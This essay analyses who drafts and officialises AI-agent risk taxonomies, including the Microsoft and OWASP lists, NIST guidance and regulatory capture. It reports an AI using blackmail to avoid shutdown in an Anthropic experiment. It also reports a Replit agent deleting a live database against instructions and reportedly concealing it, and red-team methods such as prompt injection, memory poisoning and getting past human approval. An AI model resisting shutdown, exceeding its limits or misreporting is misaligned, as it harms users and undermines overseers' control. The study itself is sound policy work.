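# Who Should Define the Official Categories of Risk for AI Agents

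## How a list of risks becomes official

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can order stock for a shop rather than just suggest what to order, as a chatbot might. The term has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). But most descriptions include a general-purpose AI model, software that lets the model use tools, and a goal that somebody has given it.

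In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, which meant choosing the stock, setting the prices and trying to make a profit. Claude easily found suppliers for speciality drinks, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) in *Regulating AI Agents*. But it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The sums were small, but anyone recording what went wrong would have had to decide what to call it. It might count as a security failure, because employees talked the agent into bad prices, or simply as poor shopkeeping.

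A risk taxonomy is an organised list of categories into which people sort possible or actual harms. Developers (the companies that build AI models or agents), security practitioners, academics and government bodies all write them. Taxonomies matter because other people plan their work around them.

Testing is the clearest example of how a list of risks becomes official. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events and compares them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all of which are triggered by an attacker. The registry includes 92 failures that no attacker triggered. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test without its developer learning anything about failures of that kind.

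In insurance, too, the failures a scheme can identify depend on how an agent's actions are recorded. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines how one proposed scheme would have treated nine reported incidents. The scheme recognises destructive action without the user's consent as a failure. It can identify each unapproved email deletion if the agent uses a tool that records every deletion. If the agent instead deletes the emails by typing a general computer command, the scheme can flag an unapproved command, but not the lost emails.

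Reporting duties and penalties also depend on categories. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must report a serious incident only if they can establish a causal link between it and the AI system. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, so regulators cannot fine a company for breaching those duties if its product falls outside that category.

### Drafting, scoping and sorting

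Any list of risks depends on three powers, which different people often hold. Drafting is writing the categories, scoping is deciding which harms the list covers, and sorting is deciding which category a given event or product falls in.

A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A firm asks an agent to delete the files of customers who closed their accounts last year. The agent misreads a column of dates and deletes the files of 400 customers who are still paying. No attacker is involved. The firm has given the agent permission to delete any customer's file, and the agent uses only that permission.

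In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline in two versions, one where the agent's routine software tests ran on the live database and one where they ran on a temporary copy. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions in the first version and in none of the 15 sessions in the second. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, about agents that reportedly erased a user's entire drive and a folder with 15 years of family photos.

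Suppose a draft list has a dozen categories, and the two closest to the customer deletion are prompt injection and misalignment.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads to make the system act against its user's wishes. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email with concealed text that directs the user's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developer or user did not intend, with no attacker involved. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate it with an Anthropic experiment in a simulated company. Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and learned from internal emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown.

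The customer deletion is neither of these, because nobody planted an instruction and the agent was pursuing the aim it had been given when it deleted the wrong files. The Frontier Model Forum's looser definition would cover it. The Forum uses "misaligned" for actions outside an agent's intended scope and counts compounding errors among the causes. A few words in a definition can therefore determine whether an event has a named category. Events without one go into a residual "other" category, which nobody designs tests for.

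Even a well-drafted list can exclude the event through its scope. The list may cover only security incidents, and take that to mean attacks. Or it may set a severity threshold, the amount of harm an event must cause, or be able to cause, before a rule counts it. If the firm restores most of the files from a backup, the loss may fall below the threshold. Such limits are often sensible, since no list can cover everything. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, excluded comments on people's misuse of agents for cyberattacks but kept misaligned objectives in scope.

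The scope of a set of incident records can change where the danger appears to lie. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, 184 records involve real harm, and 87 of those (47%) are failures with no attacker. Neither team made a mistake; they counted different things. Wang's team counted only events in which an agent based on a language model acted through a tool, first reported since January 2025. Kumar's team went back to 2022 and also counted physical machines, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on an AI system's output. Both teams worked from public reports, so neither figure gives the rate at which agents fail.

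The last step is sorting events into the categories. Even if the list has a category for agent errors and the scope includes small losses, somebody still has to fill in the form. The developer's engineer might write "permissions too broad", which makes the event the customer's fault, while the customer might write "defective product". When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues use the one closest to the agent's decision, so they classify a deletion of the wrong database as "wrong target". A rule that picked the earliest cause could put the same event in a different category. Events can also be wrongly attributed to agents. The deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show was reported in a headline as the work of an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed it to human error.

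Under the AI Act, the company that provides an AI system usually makes the first decision about which risk category it belongs in. Classification is hard even for people with no stake in the outcome. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively assigned to one of the Act's risk categories.

All three powers depend on someone noticing the event. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files, 39% of them deletions. It found that the damage is often permanent and that users may discover it late or never.

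Better drafting would help with some of this, up to a point. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from medicine to apartheid, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal system as one that follows consistent principles, has categories that never overlap, and covers everything in its domain. They had never found a working system that did all three, and they doubted that one could exist. Money is sometimes the reason a system falls short. For example, a developer may prefer that nobody records a new species on a valuable building site. Bowker and Star conclude that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable, and dangerous rather than bad, because the people who choose the categories are making an ethical choice whether or not they notice it.

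### From a private document to law

An official category is one that a standard, regulation, statute, audit or procurement rule requires people to use. Few categories start out official, and the typical route to that status has five steps.

1. Shared vocabulary. People outside the author's organisation adopt the names because they need a common language. Kumar and colleagues matched their records to a list of agent risks from OWASP, a community of security practitioners, and marked 36 of the 487 as outside that list's scope. Nobody obliged them to use it.
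2. Voluntary guidance. An industry body or public agency recommends precautions and arranges them under the categories.
3. Technical standard. A standards body turns the guidance into requirements that a firm can meet or fail.
4. Audit or procurement condition. Auditors check firms against the standard, or large buyers refuse to sign without it. A firm that wants the contract now has little choice, although no law applies.
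5. Statute. Legislators write the categories into law, or give legal weight to a document that contains them.

These steps don't always happen in the same order. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but left much of the detail to standards and a voluntary code of practice. A company may show compliance some other way, but one that follows the code is legally presumed to have met the matching duties, so the code carries legal weight even though it is voluntary.

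The standards committee's members come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack the money or do not know that they can. The committee's standards were late, which Gardhouse and colleagues identify as a key reason EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Categories also get harder to change as they move toward official status. Bowker and Star note that standards are hard to change and expensive to replace, and that the best one does not necessarily win. A standard may prevail because of good marketing or because the right gatekeepers already use it. For AI agents, the choices with the most lasting effects may therefore come at the first step, when a list is still a private document and few outsiders have a reason to object to it.

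### What to expect from authors

People who write a list of risks might be expected to leave out those that would hurt their own interests. A developer has more reason to omit "agent deletes the wrong files", which is a fault in the product, than "prompt injection", for which an attacker is partly to blame. *Brainrot* (2026) makes the broader complaint that corporate initiatives shape the priorities of AI safety, and that the loss of human skills and addiction to AI get too little attention.

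Academics call this worry regulatory capture, which means steering rules towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which AI meets: fast innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

Regulatory capture is hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require that policy be steered towards the industry's interests consistently or repeatedly, and by the industry's own intent and action. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of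 it. A rule that suits an industry is not enough evidence, because it could also result from coincidence, a regulator's mistake or good policy.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon the US attorney general, advised a railway president that the new federal railway commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it proves only that Olney expected capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence in this field an open secret.

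They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule at all or with a completely new one. In weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefit of a rule that still does more good than harm. A list of agent risks with one self-serving gap would probably be an example of weak capture, and the remedy would be to fill the gap. Strictly speaking, nobody can capture a private list, because it is not yet regulation, so the charge makes sense only once the list has started to become official.

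For AI rules, the evidence of capture by companies is mixed so far. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for a given length of comment, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators by swamping them with technical material in written comments, but it doesn't show what happens in private meetings or in the drafting of the lists that regulators later borrow.

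The rival view is that those closest to a technology see its failures first, so their lists should be the fullest and the earliest. The vending machine and blackmail experiments support this view, since Anthropic ran and published both on its own model. But several parties could count as closest. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the firms that build models usually have the most technical expertise, while those that build products on the models or use them know more about the setting. A model's developer cannot fully foresee what will happen when somebody else connects the model to a customer database.

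Both expectations arise because regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce, a point Tran and colleagues take from earlier work on capture. A gap that suits whoever wrote the list therefore proves little by itself. Dates and documents are better evidence. If an author knew of a failure, stood to lose from naming it and pressed regulators to leave it out, the charge of capture should be taken seriously. If outsiders with nothing to lose left the same gap, habit is a likelier explanation, since a security specialist, for example, is used to looking for attackers. If a company's list named a failure years before any other list did, the company's closeness to the technology was useful, whatever it stood to gain.

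## Lists written by companies and security practitioners

Some of the best-known lists of what can go wrong with AI agents come from people who build agents or defend them against attackers. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. OWASP, a community of security practitioners, released a list of ten risks for agents that December. In August 2026 OWASP also checked an older list, on applications built with language models, against thousands of recorded incidents, which allows an unusual comparison between the risks practitioners worry about and what has gone wrong.

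### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

The red team built its first version from failures it had already found in Microsoft's own agents. Groups across the company then vetted the draft, including the research division, the Office of Responsible AI and several teams building agents. The red team also interviewed practitioners outside the company to "polish the taxonomy further", as Microsoft put it. These practitioners had a say, but mostly on categories that Microsoft staff had already drafted.

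Version 1 divides failures into security and safety. A security failure damages the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the agent system, for example by letting an attacker change what the agent is trying to do. A safety failure often harms users or society, as when an agent serves some users worse than others without being told to. The red team also separated failures unique to agents, such as those in messages between agents, from older problems that matter more in agents, such as bias and hallucination (confident output that is false). The hypothetical deletion of 400 customers' files would probably count as a safety failure, since it harmed the user but left the agent working.

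Version 2 followed in June 2026, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the update. First, free software for building agents had spread faster than security teams were ready for. An audit of one example, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its release in January 2026. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and 99 entries for MCP-related software were added to the public record of software flaws in 2025. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does, had moved from research into products. Fourth, the red team had spent a year attacking agents in actual use, whereas version 1 was largely a forecast.

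The new version adds seven categories:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** tampering with the plugins and other outside components an agent relies on.
- **Goal hijacking:** redirecting what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** one agent gaining powers by making false claims to another.
- **Computer use agent visual attack:** misleading an agent through what appears on a screen.
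- **Session context contamination:** slanting a long session with material introduced early on.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** exploiting weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents to tools.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** an agent revealing how it is built.

Almost all of the seven additions describe attacks. Disclosure can happen simply because somebody asks, but Microsoft included it because the answer helps an attacker. The additions focus on attacks because they come from red-teamers, who play the attacker. A year of their work shows what attackers can do, but it will not turn up an agent that misreads a column of dates during ordinary use. None of the additions would cover the customer deletion, although the safety half of version 1 still might.

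Microsoft reports that the year of testing confirmed some of version 1's predictions, falsified others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. The confirmed predictions include ways of getting past the human who approves an agent's actions, which the red team exploited more consistently than any other failure. They also include prompt injection through outside content and the poisoning of an agent's memory, which both came up often. Unfortunately, the announcement does not identify the predictions that failed. A category that testing did not support is a candidate for removal, but Microsoft announced seven additions and no removals.

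Microsoft published the finding that its own staff very often got past human approval, one of the main safeguards a seller of agents can offer, so it doesn't look like the company was hiding its product's faults. A better explanation for the gap in version 2 is who did the testing and what they were looking for.

Microsoft calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Threat modelling means examining a design for what could go wrong and what would prevent it. Yet in the same announcement, Microsoft tells red-teamers to treat the seven new categories as mandatory. If other companies' testers follow that advice, the categories will influence what counts as a tested agent, even though no regulator chose them.

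### How a company's matrix became MITRE ATLAS

An earlier Microsoft project led to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2019 the company published one of the industry's first lists of how AI systems fail. In 2020 it worked with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and eleven other organisations on the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which covered security failures and grew into ATLAS.

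Other security guides now use ATLAS as a common reference. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, refers readers to ATLAS for general threats, and OWASP (2026) maps its latest list for language-model applications to it. This happened without any action by legislators. Twelve other organisations joined the work, and ATLAS now carries the name of a body that sells no AI model, which probably made it easier for Microsoft's competitors to use.

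The scope also narrowed. The 2019 list covered failure modes of AI systems in general, while the later, publicly hosted matrix covered security. A project about adversaries will naturally produce a list of attacks, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that anyone wanted to hide accidents. But people who use such a list as their general vocabulary for AI failures also adopt its narrower scope.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

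OWASP became known for its list of the top ten security risks for web applications. It published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names incidents for six of the ten entries.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker replaces the agent's aim with another | EchoLeak |
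| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component misleads the agent | GitHub MCP exploit |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False material in memory shapes later actions | Gemini memory attack |
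| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

Of the six incidents, only Replit involved neither an attacker nor a researcher acting as one. The entries also tend to assume an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, illustrates tool misuse with an agent that has to clear out old items but deletes valid records because an attacker has tricked it into treating them as old. The customer deletion is almost the same, but without an attacker. The clearest exception is the entry for cascading failures, which covers a simple fault as well as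 a malicious event.

The Replit case shows why it matters how an incident is categorized. Sotiropoulos describes an agent that invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted the company's production database and then, in the words of Replit's chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". On that account, "rogue agent" is a fair label. But in the reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, newer models wiped the live data only when routine tests ran on the live database. This cannot establish what the original agent did, but it suggests that how the databases were arranged mattered a great deal. A team that read only the label "rogue agent" might not think to check the database setup.

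There is also evidence that the categories can be applied more broadly than their descriptions suggest. Kumar and colleagues placed only 36 of their records outside the scope of an OWASP list of agent risks. Their registry includes 92 failures with no attacker, so they must have placed at least 56 of those on the list. A broad reading can fit many accidents into categories written with attacks in mind, but people who design tests from the descriptions may read them more narrowly.

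### Who wrote the agentic list

More than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025). One of the list's leaders, Keren Katz, works at the security company Tenable, and another, John Sotiropoulos, was then head of AI security at the technology firm Kainos. A review board of eleven people evaluated the draft. Six work for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Oracle and Zenity, which sells security for agents. Two work for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and one, Apostol Vassilev, is a scientist at NIST. The other two are a cybersecurity author and an adviser to the UN and the EU. According to OWASP's press release, the European Commission was also represented on the board, and the adviser is the closest match among the names on Sotiropoulos's slides.

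Two of the board members also worked on Microsoft's taxonomy, Pete Bryan as its lead and Dan Jones as a contributor. Microsoft's taxonomy in turn refers to OWASP's threat guide. Both lists name memory poisoning, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two teams had worked independently. OWASP published first, despite Microsoft's closeness to the technology. Its series on agents opened with the threat guide in February 2025, two months before the first version of Microsoft's taxonomy.

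Vendors also pay for some of OWASP's work. The threat guide ends with pages of sponsors and supporters, and OWASP (2026) announced four more sponsors in September: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Many of the endorsements published with the agentic list came from security vendors. One, HUMAN, used its endorsement to recommend its own product for governing agents. A firm that sells protection against attackers benefits when buyers worry about attacks, and benefits much less when a list includes an agent's own errors, such as misreading dates.

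But that is only a motive. To show influence, a critic would need something like an early draft with an entry that later disappeared, and a comment from a sponsor asking for its removal. The drafts received thousands of comments, so the evidence to settle the question may well exist.

Professional habit explains the emphasis just as well. The threat guide defines threat modelling as analysing a system from an adversary's perspective, and people who work that way will mostly find threats from adversaries. The guide also leaves general threats to OWASP's other lists, including the one for language-model applications, which has an entry for misinformation. A harm missing from one OWASP list may therefore appear in another.

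### How far the list has travelled towards official status

The early adopters that OWASP names are mostly companies. Besides Microsoft's taxonomy, Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention an NVIDIA safety framework that draws heavily on OWASP's guide to threat modelling, and Amazon and Microsoft products that refer to the guide or build it in. These use the documents behind the top ten, which was itself brand new at the time.

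The list's links to government are mainly through individuals. Vassilev praised it in OWASP's press release for setting "a new standard", and NIST hosts Sotiropoulos's slides on its website, but neither means NIST has adopted the categories. Sotiropoulos, one of the people who led the drafting of the list, also wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity. That guide is now part of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Ideas can pass between private lists and official guidance through people who work on both, even when the documents don't cite each other.

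OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate project from the agentic top ten, claims to have shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. If so, practitioners' guidance is already influencing the standards that will define compliance with the Act. But because the Exchange is a separate document, its influence would not show that the top ten's categories have entered European law.

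Audits are at an earlier stage. Sotiropoulos's slides mention a planned mapping between the agentic list and AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents. A mapping shows an auditor which requirement matches which risk, but does not oblige anyone to test for all ten. Alongside the list, OWASP launched an "adoption challenge" that offers organisations recognition and certification for putting the list into practice. In early 2026, the agentic list was a shared vocabulary and voluntary guidance, and OWASP was working to connect it to audits.

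### A vote checked against incidents

OWASP's older list covers applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most current agents. Practitioners chose the risks in the earlier editions using only their own judgement. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out.

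For the 2026 edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records, and the other 1,075, about 14%, didn't have enough detail. In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter.

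| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

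Eight of the ten entries changed rank, and OWASP renamed and broadened one of them. The list still covers the same ten subjects as in 2025, so the incidents affected their order but not which subjects were included.

The vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. They disagreed most on prompt injection and misinformation. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Misinformation would have been near the top, although practitioners voted it near the bottom. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security testing, calls this the widest gap on the list.

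Prompt injection ranked outside the top ten on incidents, so at least ten other risks ranked above it. The published list includes prompt injection and only nine others, so at least one risk with a higher incident ranking is missing from it. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Invicti names that risk.

Excessive agency best fits the customer deletion. Among the leading risks, it rose the most when votes and incidents were combined. It covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whether or not there is an attacker. The usual causes are too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. An agent with permission to delete any customer's file is an example. However, the label draws attention to the permissions the firm granted and away from the agent's mistake in misreading the dates.

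The boundary between OWASP's two lists also makes incidents harder to sort. The language-model list covers models that serve as components of an application, and the agentic list covers models that act. An agent's mistaken deletion therefore belongs on the agentic list, where the nearest entry is tool misuse, which involves an attacker. The lists refer to each other, so a careful reader will find the better category on the language-model list, but someone filling in a form in a hurry may miss it.

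Larry Maccherone, the founder of a software company, has criticised the high ranking of excessive agency. He argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security holes, so restricting it could leave organisations less secure. His objection applies more to restricting agency as a remedy than to the ranking, since an agent can have wide freedom to repair code without having permission to delete customers' files.

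Official reporting duties do not necessarily follow the practitioners' ranking. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act governs products, not how customers deploy agents. A firm that gives its agent too many permissions may have no vulnerability to report, and an accidental deletion involves no exploitation. The duty will therefore produce more records of attacks but few, if any, of the accidents that make up part of OWASP's third-ranked risk.

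### How the weights decide the ranking

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight than the incident data because the list is meant to reflect consensus, and because one noisy year of incidents could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted to let incidents move an entry by a tier where the data and the vote differed widely, but not rewrite the list.

An example with invented scores shows what this choice does. Suppose practitioners give risk A 10 points out of 10, and the incident record gives it 1. Risk B gets 3 points from practitioners and 10 from the record. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to the vote, each risk's score is:

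score = *w* × vote + (1 − *w*) × incidents

| Weight on vote : incidents | Risk A | Risk B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 : 25 | 7.75 | 4.75 | A |
| 60 : 40 | 6.40 | 5.80 | A |
| 50 : 50 | 5.50 | 6.50 | B |

The two risks are the same in each row. A leads when the vote has more than 56.25% of the weight, and B leads when it has less.

When the vote counts for 75% of the score and incidents for 25%, a risk that trails another in the vote can overtake it only if its lead on incidents is more than three times its deficit in the vote. On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible lead is nine points, so a risk that trails by three points or more in the vote can never overtake, whatever its incident record. OWASP may have used a different scale, but on any fixed scale, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight limits in advance how large an error by the practitioners the incident data can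 correct.

Caution about the incident data is reasonable because public databases miss unreported incidents, one year may be unusual, and the classifiers could not sort a seventh of the records. These limits support giving the vote some extra weight, but they don't explain why it should count for 75% rather than 60%. OWASP could avoid much of the problem by publishing each risk's two scores side by side. Readers could then work out the weight at which prompt injection would lose first place and judge whether that weight seems reasonable.

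### Why prompt injection is rare in the record

In its 2026 list, OWASP attributes the low incident count for its top-ranked risk to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is plausible, just as few deaths from a disease may show that vaccination works. But the same reasoning could protect any favoured risk from any evidence. If a high count is taken as evidence that a risk is serious, and a low count as evidence that people are defending against it well, the count can never lower the ranking.

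Other evidence is mixed. Microsoft's red team found that prompt injection through outside content was its most reliable way into agents already in use. This supports the voters' view that the danger is real, but it fits less well with the idea that defences are keeping injection out, because those defences should have stopped the red team more often. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The two positions are compatible if the protection comes from limits on the agent's permissions. An injection may fool the model and still do no harm because the agent isn't allowed to do anything dangerous, in which case there may be nothing to report.

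Several kinds of evidence would test the explanation:

- **Weak and strong defences.** If OWASP is right, organisations with weak defences should have more injection incidents than well-defended ones that run similar agents. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route, so incidents should also be more common there, relative to use, than with ordinary text.
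- **Blocked attempts.** Companies could share counts of the injections they stopped. Many attempts and few successes would support OWASP. If there were few attempts, attackers may simply have easier options.
- **A second reading of the records.** An injection that leaks private data could go under "prompt injection", after the cause, or under "sensitive information disclosure", after the result. People could reread a random sample of the 6,639 records and mark both. If many of the leaks began with an injection, the low count would partly be a product of the sorting.

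The last of these would take the least work, because OWASP already has the records. It would also show whether the classifiers treated other risks the same way. Supply chain attacks, for instance, can also lead to data leaks.

### Why practitioners underrated misinformation

The 2026 edition explains its treatment of misinformation by saying that a wrong answer now leads to a wrong action more often than voters assume. The 2025 edition mostly described people trusting fluent but false replies. In 2026, a model's output may trigger a tool or instruct another agent. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a serious vulnerability that a coding assistant reported but that does not exist.

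The choice of databases may have widened the gap. A database of AI harms is a natural place to report a false answer, whereas vulnerability databases mainly collect software flaws, so a different mix of the two could have moved misinformation up or down. A raw count also treats an incident that wasted three hours the same as a major data breach. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners are worried about, while the incidents measure what has caused harm.

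Still, the gap is consistent with professional habit, because security practitioners spend their careers dealing with attackers and misinformation can occur without one. Self-interest is a weaker explanation, since the voters had little obvious reason to play misinformation down and OWASP published the discrepancy itself. If habit is the cause, more votes from the same profession will not correct the gap, but it might help to include people who deal with wrong answers every day, such as customer-service managers or hospital pharmacists.

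## The US standards agency and the security of agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the agency in the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards, including standards for cybersecurity. It doesn't build agents or sell protection for them, unlike the companies that employ most of the people who produced the Microsoft and OWASP lists. Much of its work on agents comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and writes guidance. If commercial interest were the main reason that lists of agent risks concentrate on attackers, NIST's documents should cover accidents better. But in March 2026 Anthropic told NIST that its documents had no category for an important kind of accident.

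### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST is not a regulator, as the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive notes, and a company that ignores its guidance breaks no law. But Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts, government buyers and insurers to adopt whatever NIST publishes on agents.

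If a clinic's scheduling agent cancels a week of appointments by mistake and a patient sues, the court has to decide whether the clinic took reasonable care. The patient's lawyer can point to a NIST document that recommends limiting what an agent may cancel. A government hospital can copy the recommendation into its contract with a software supplier, and an insurer can put it on an application form. The clinic therefore has to take NIST's recommendation seriously even though legislators have not acted.

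Organizations that adopt NIST's recommendations also adopt its categories. If NIST has a detailed vocabulary for attacks but none for an agent's own mistakes, contracts and insurance forms will probably have the same imbalance.

### What NIST asked about

On 8 January 2026, CAISI published a request for information on the security of agents. The answers would inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

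In the request, NIST asked about three kinds of risk. The first was attacks through data, where somebody feeds a model harmful material while it is working, as in prompt injection, or poisons its training data. The second was backdoors, which are hidden behaviours deliberately built into a model. The third was harm from models that nobody has tampered with. Such a model might, for example, pursue misaligned objectives or game its specification, meeting the letter of a goal in a way nobody wanted.

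So NIST did include accidents, but only when an uncompromised model's behaviour threatened confidentiality, availability or integrity. In security, confidentiality means that the wrong people can't see information, availability means that the right people can get at it, and integrity means that nobody has improperly changed it. The hypothetical deletion of 400 paying customers' files meets the condition, because the firm can no longer get at the files. The vending machine that sold metal cubes below cost doesn't meet it, because the machine lost money but no information leaked, disappeared or changed.

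NIST also did not want comments on chatbots that don't act on their own, the security of generative AI in general, or people's use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. These exclusions were reasonable, because NIST had already drafted separate guidance on misuse, and a request about everything would have produced answers that were hard to compare.

The request already contained all these limits when it appeared, two months before the 9 March deadline for comments, so the companies' comments cannot have set its scope. Companies may have influenced it earlier, since CAISI and the developers already worked together. Anthropic mentions a voluntary agreement under which CAISI tested several versions of Claude before their release. But testing requires such contact, which isn't evidence that anyone asked NIST to narrow its questions.

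The wording of the invitation probably mattered more. NIST addressed it "particularly" to "AI agent developers, deployers, and computer security researchers". It marked nine questions as priorities for people short of time. One was about how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, which the firm with the deleted files would want to know. None came from the last group, where NIST asked whether there was anything to learn from fields outside AI and cybersecurity. An expert on hospital errors could have replied, but little in the request suggested that NIST wanted to hear from one.

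### Who answered

Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had sent comments, which is the docket's total for everything submitted. Wallsten and Lam counted just over 80 after setting aside comments they did not consider substantive, but they don't explain how they decided. NIST may also not have posted every submission, since it promised to post only relevant ones, and the document numbers in Wallsten and Lam's list go no higher than 535.

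Wallsten and Lam link to about 70 filings, most of them from companies and trade groups and roughly a dozen from universities, think tanks, non-profits and public bodies. Their list doesn't include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, which sent NIST a long, detailed response. A reader who relied on the list alone would underestimate how much some commenters wanted NIST to do.

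### What companies and trade groups wanted

Most of the filers that Wallsten and Lam reviewed, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than write a new one. Amazon argued that limits on agents could serve as a "security box" that makes them easier to deploy. Filers ranked prompt injection through outside content as the top threat, as OWASP's voters did. Several companies told NIST that a model's own resistance to prompt injection was not enough, and that some fixed control outside the model had to stop dangerous actions.

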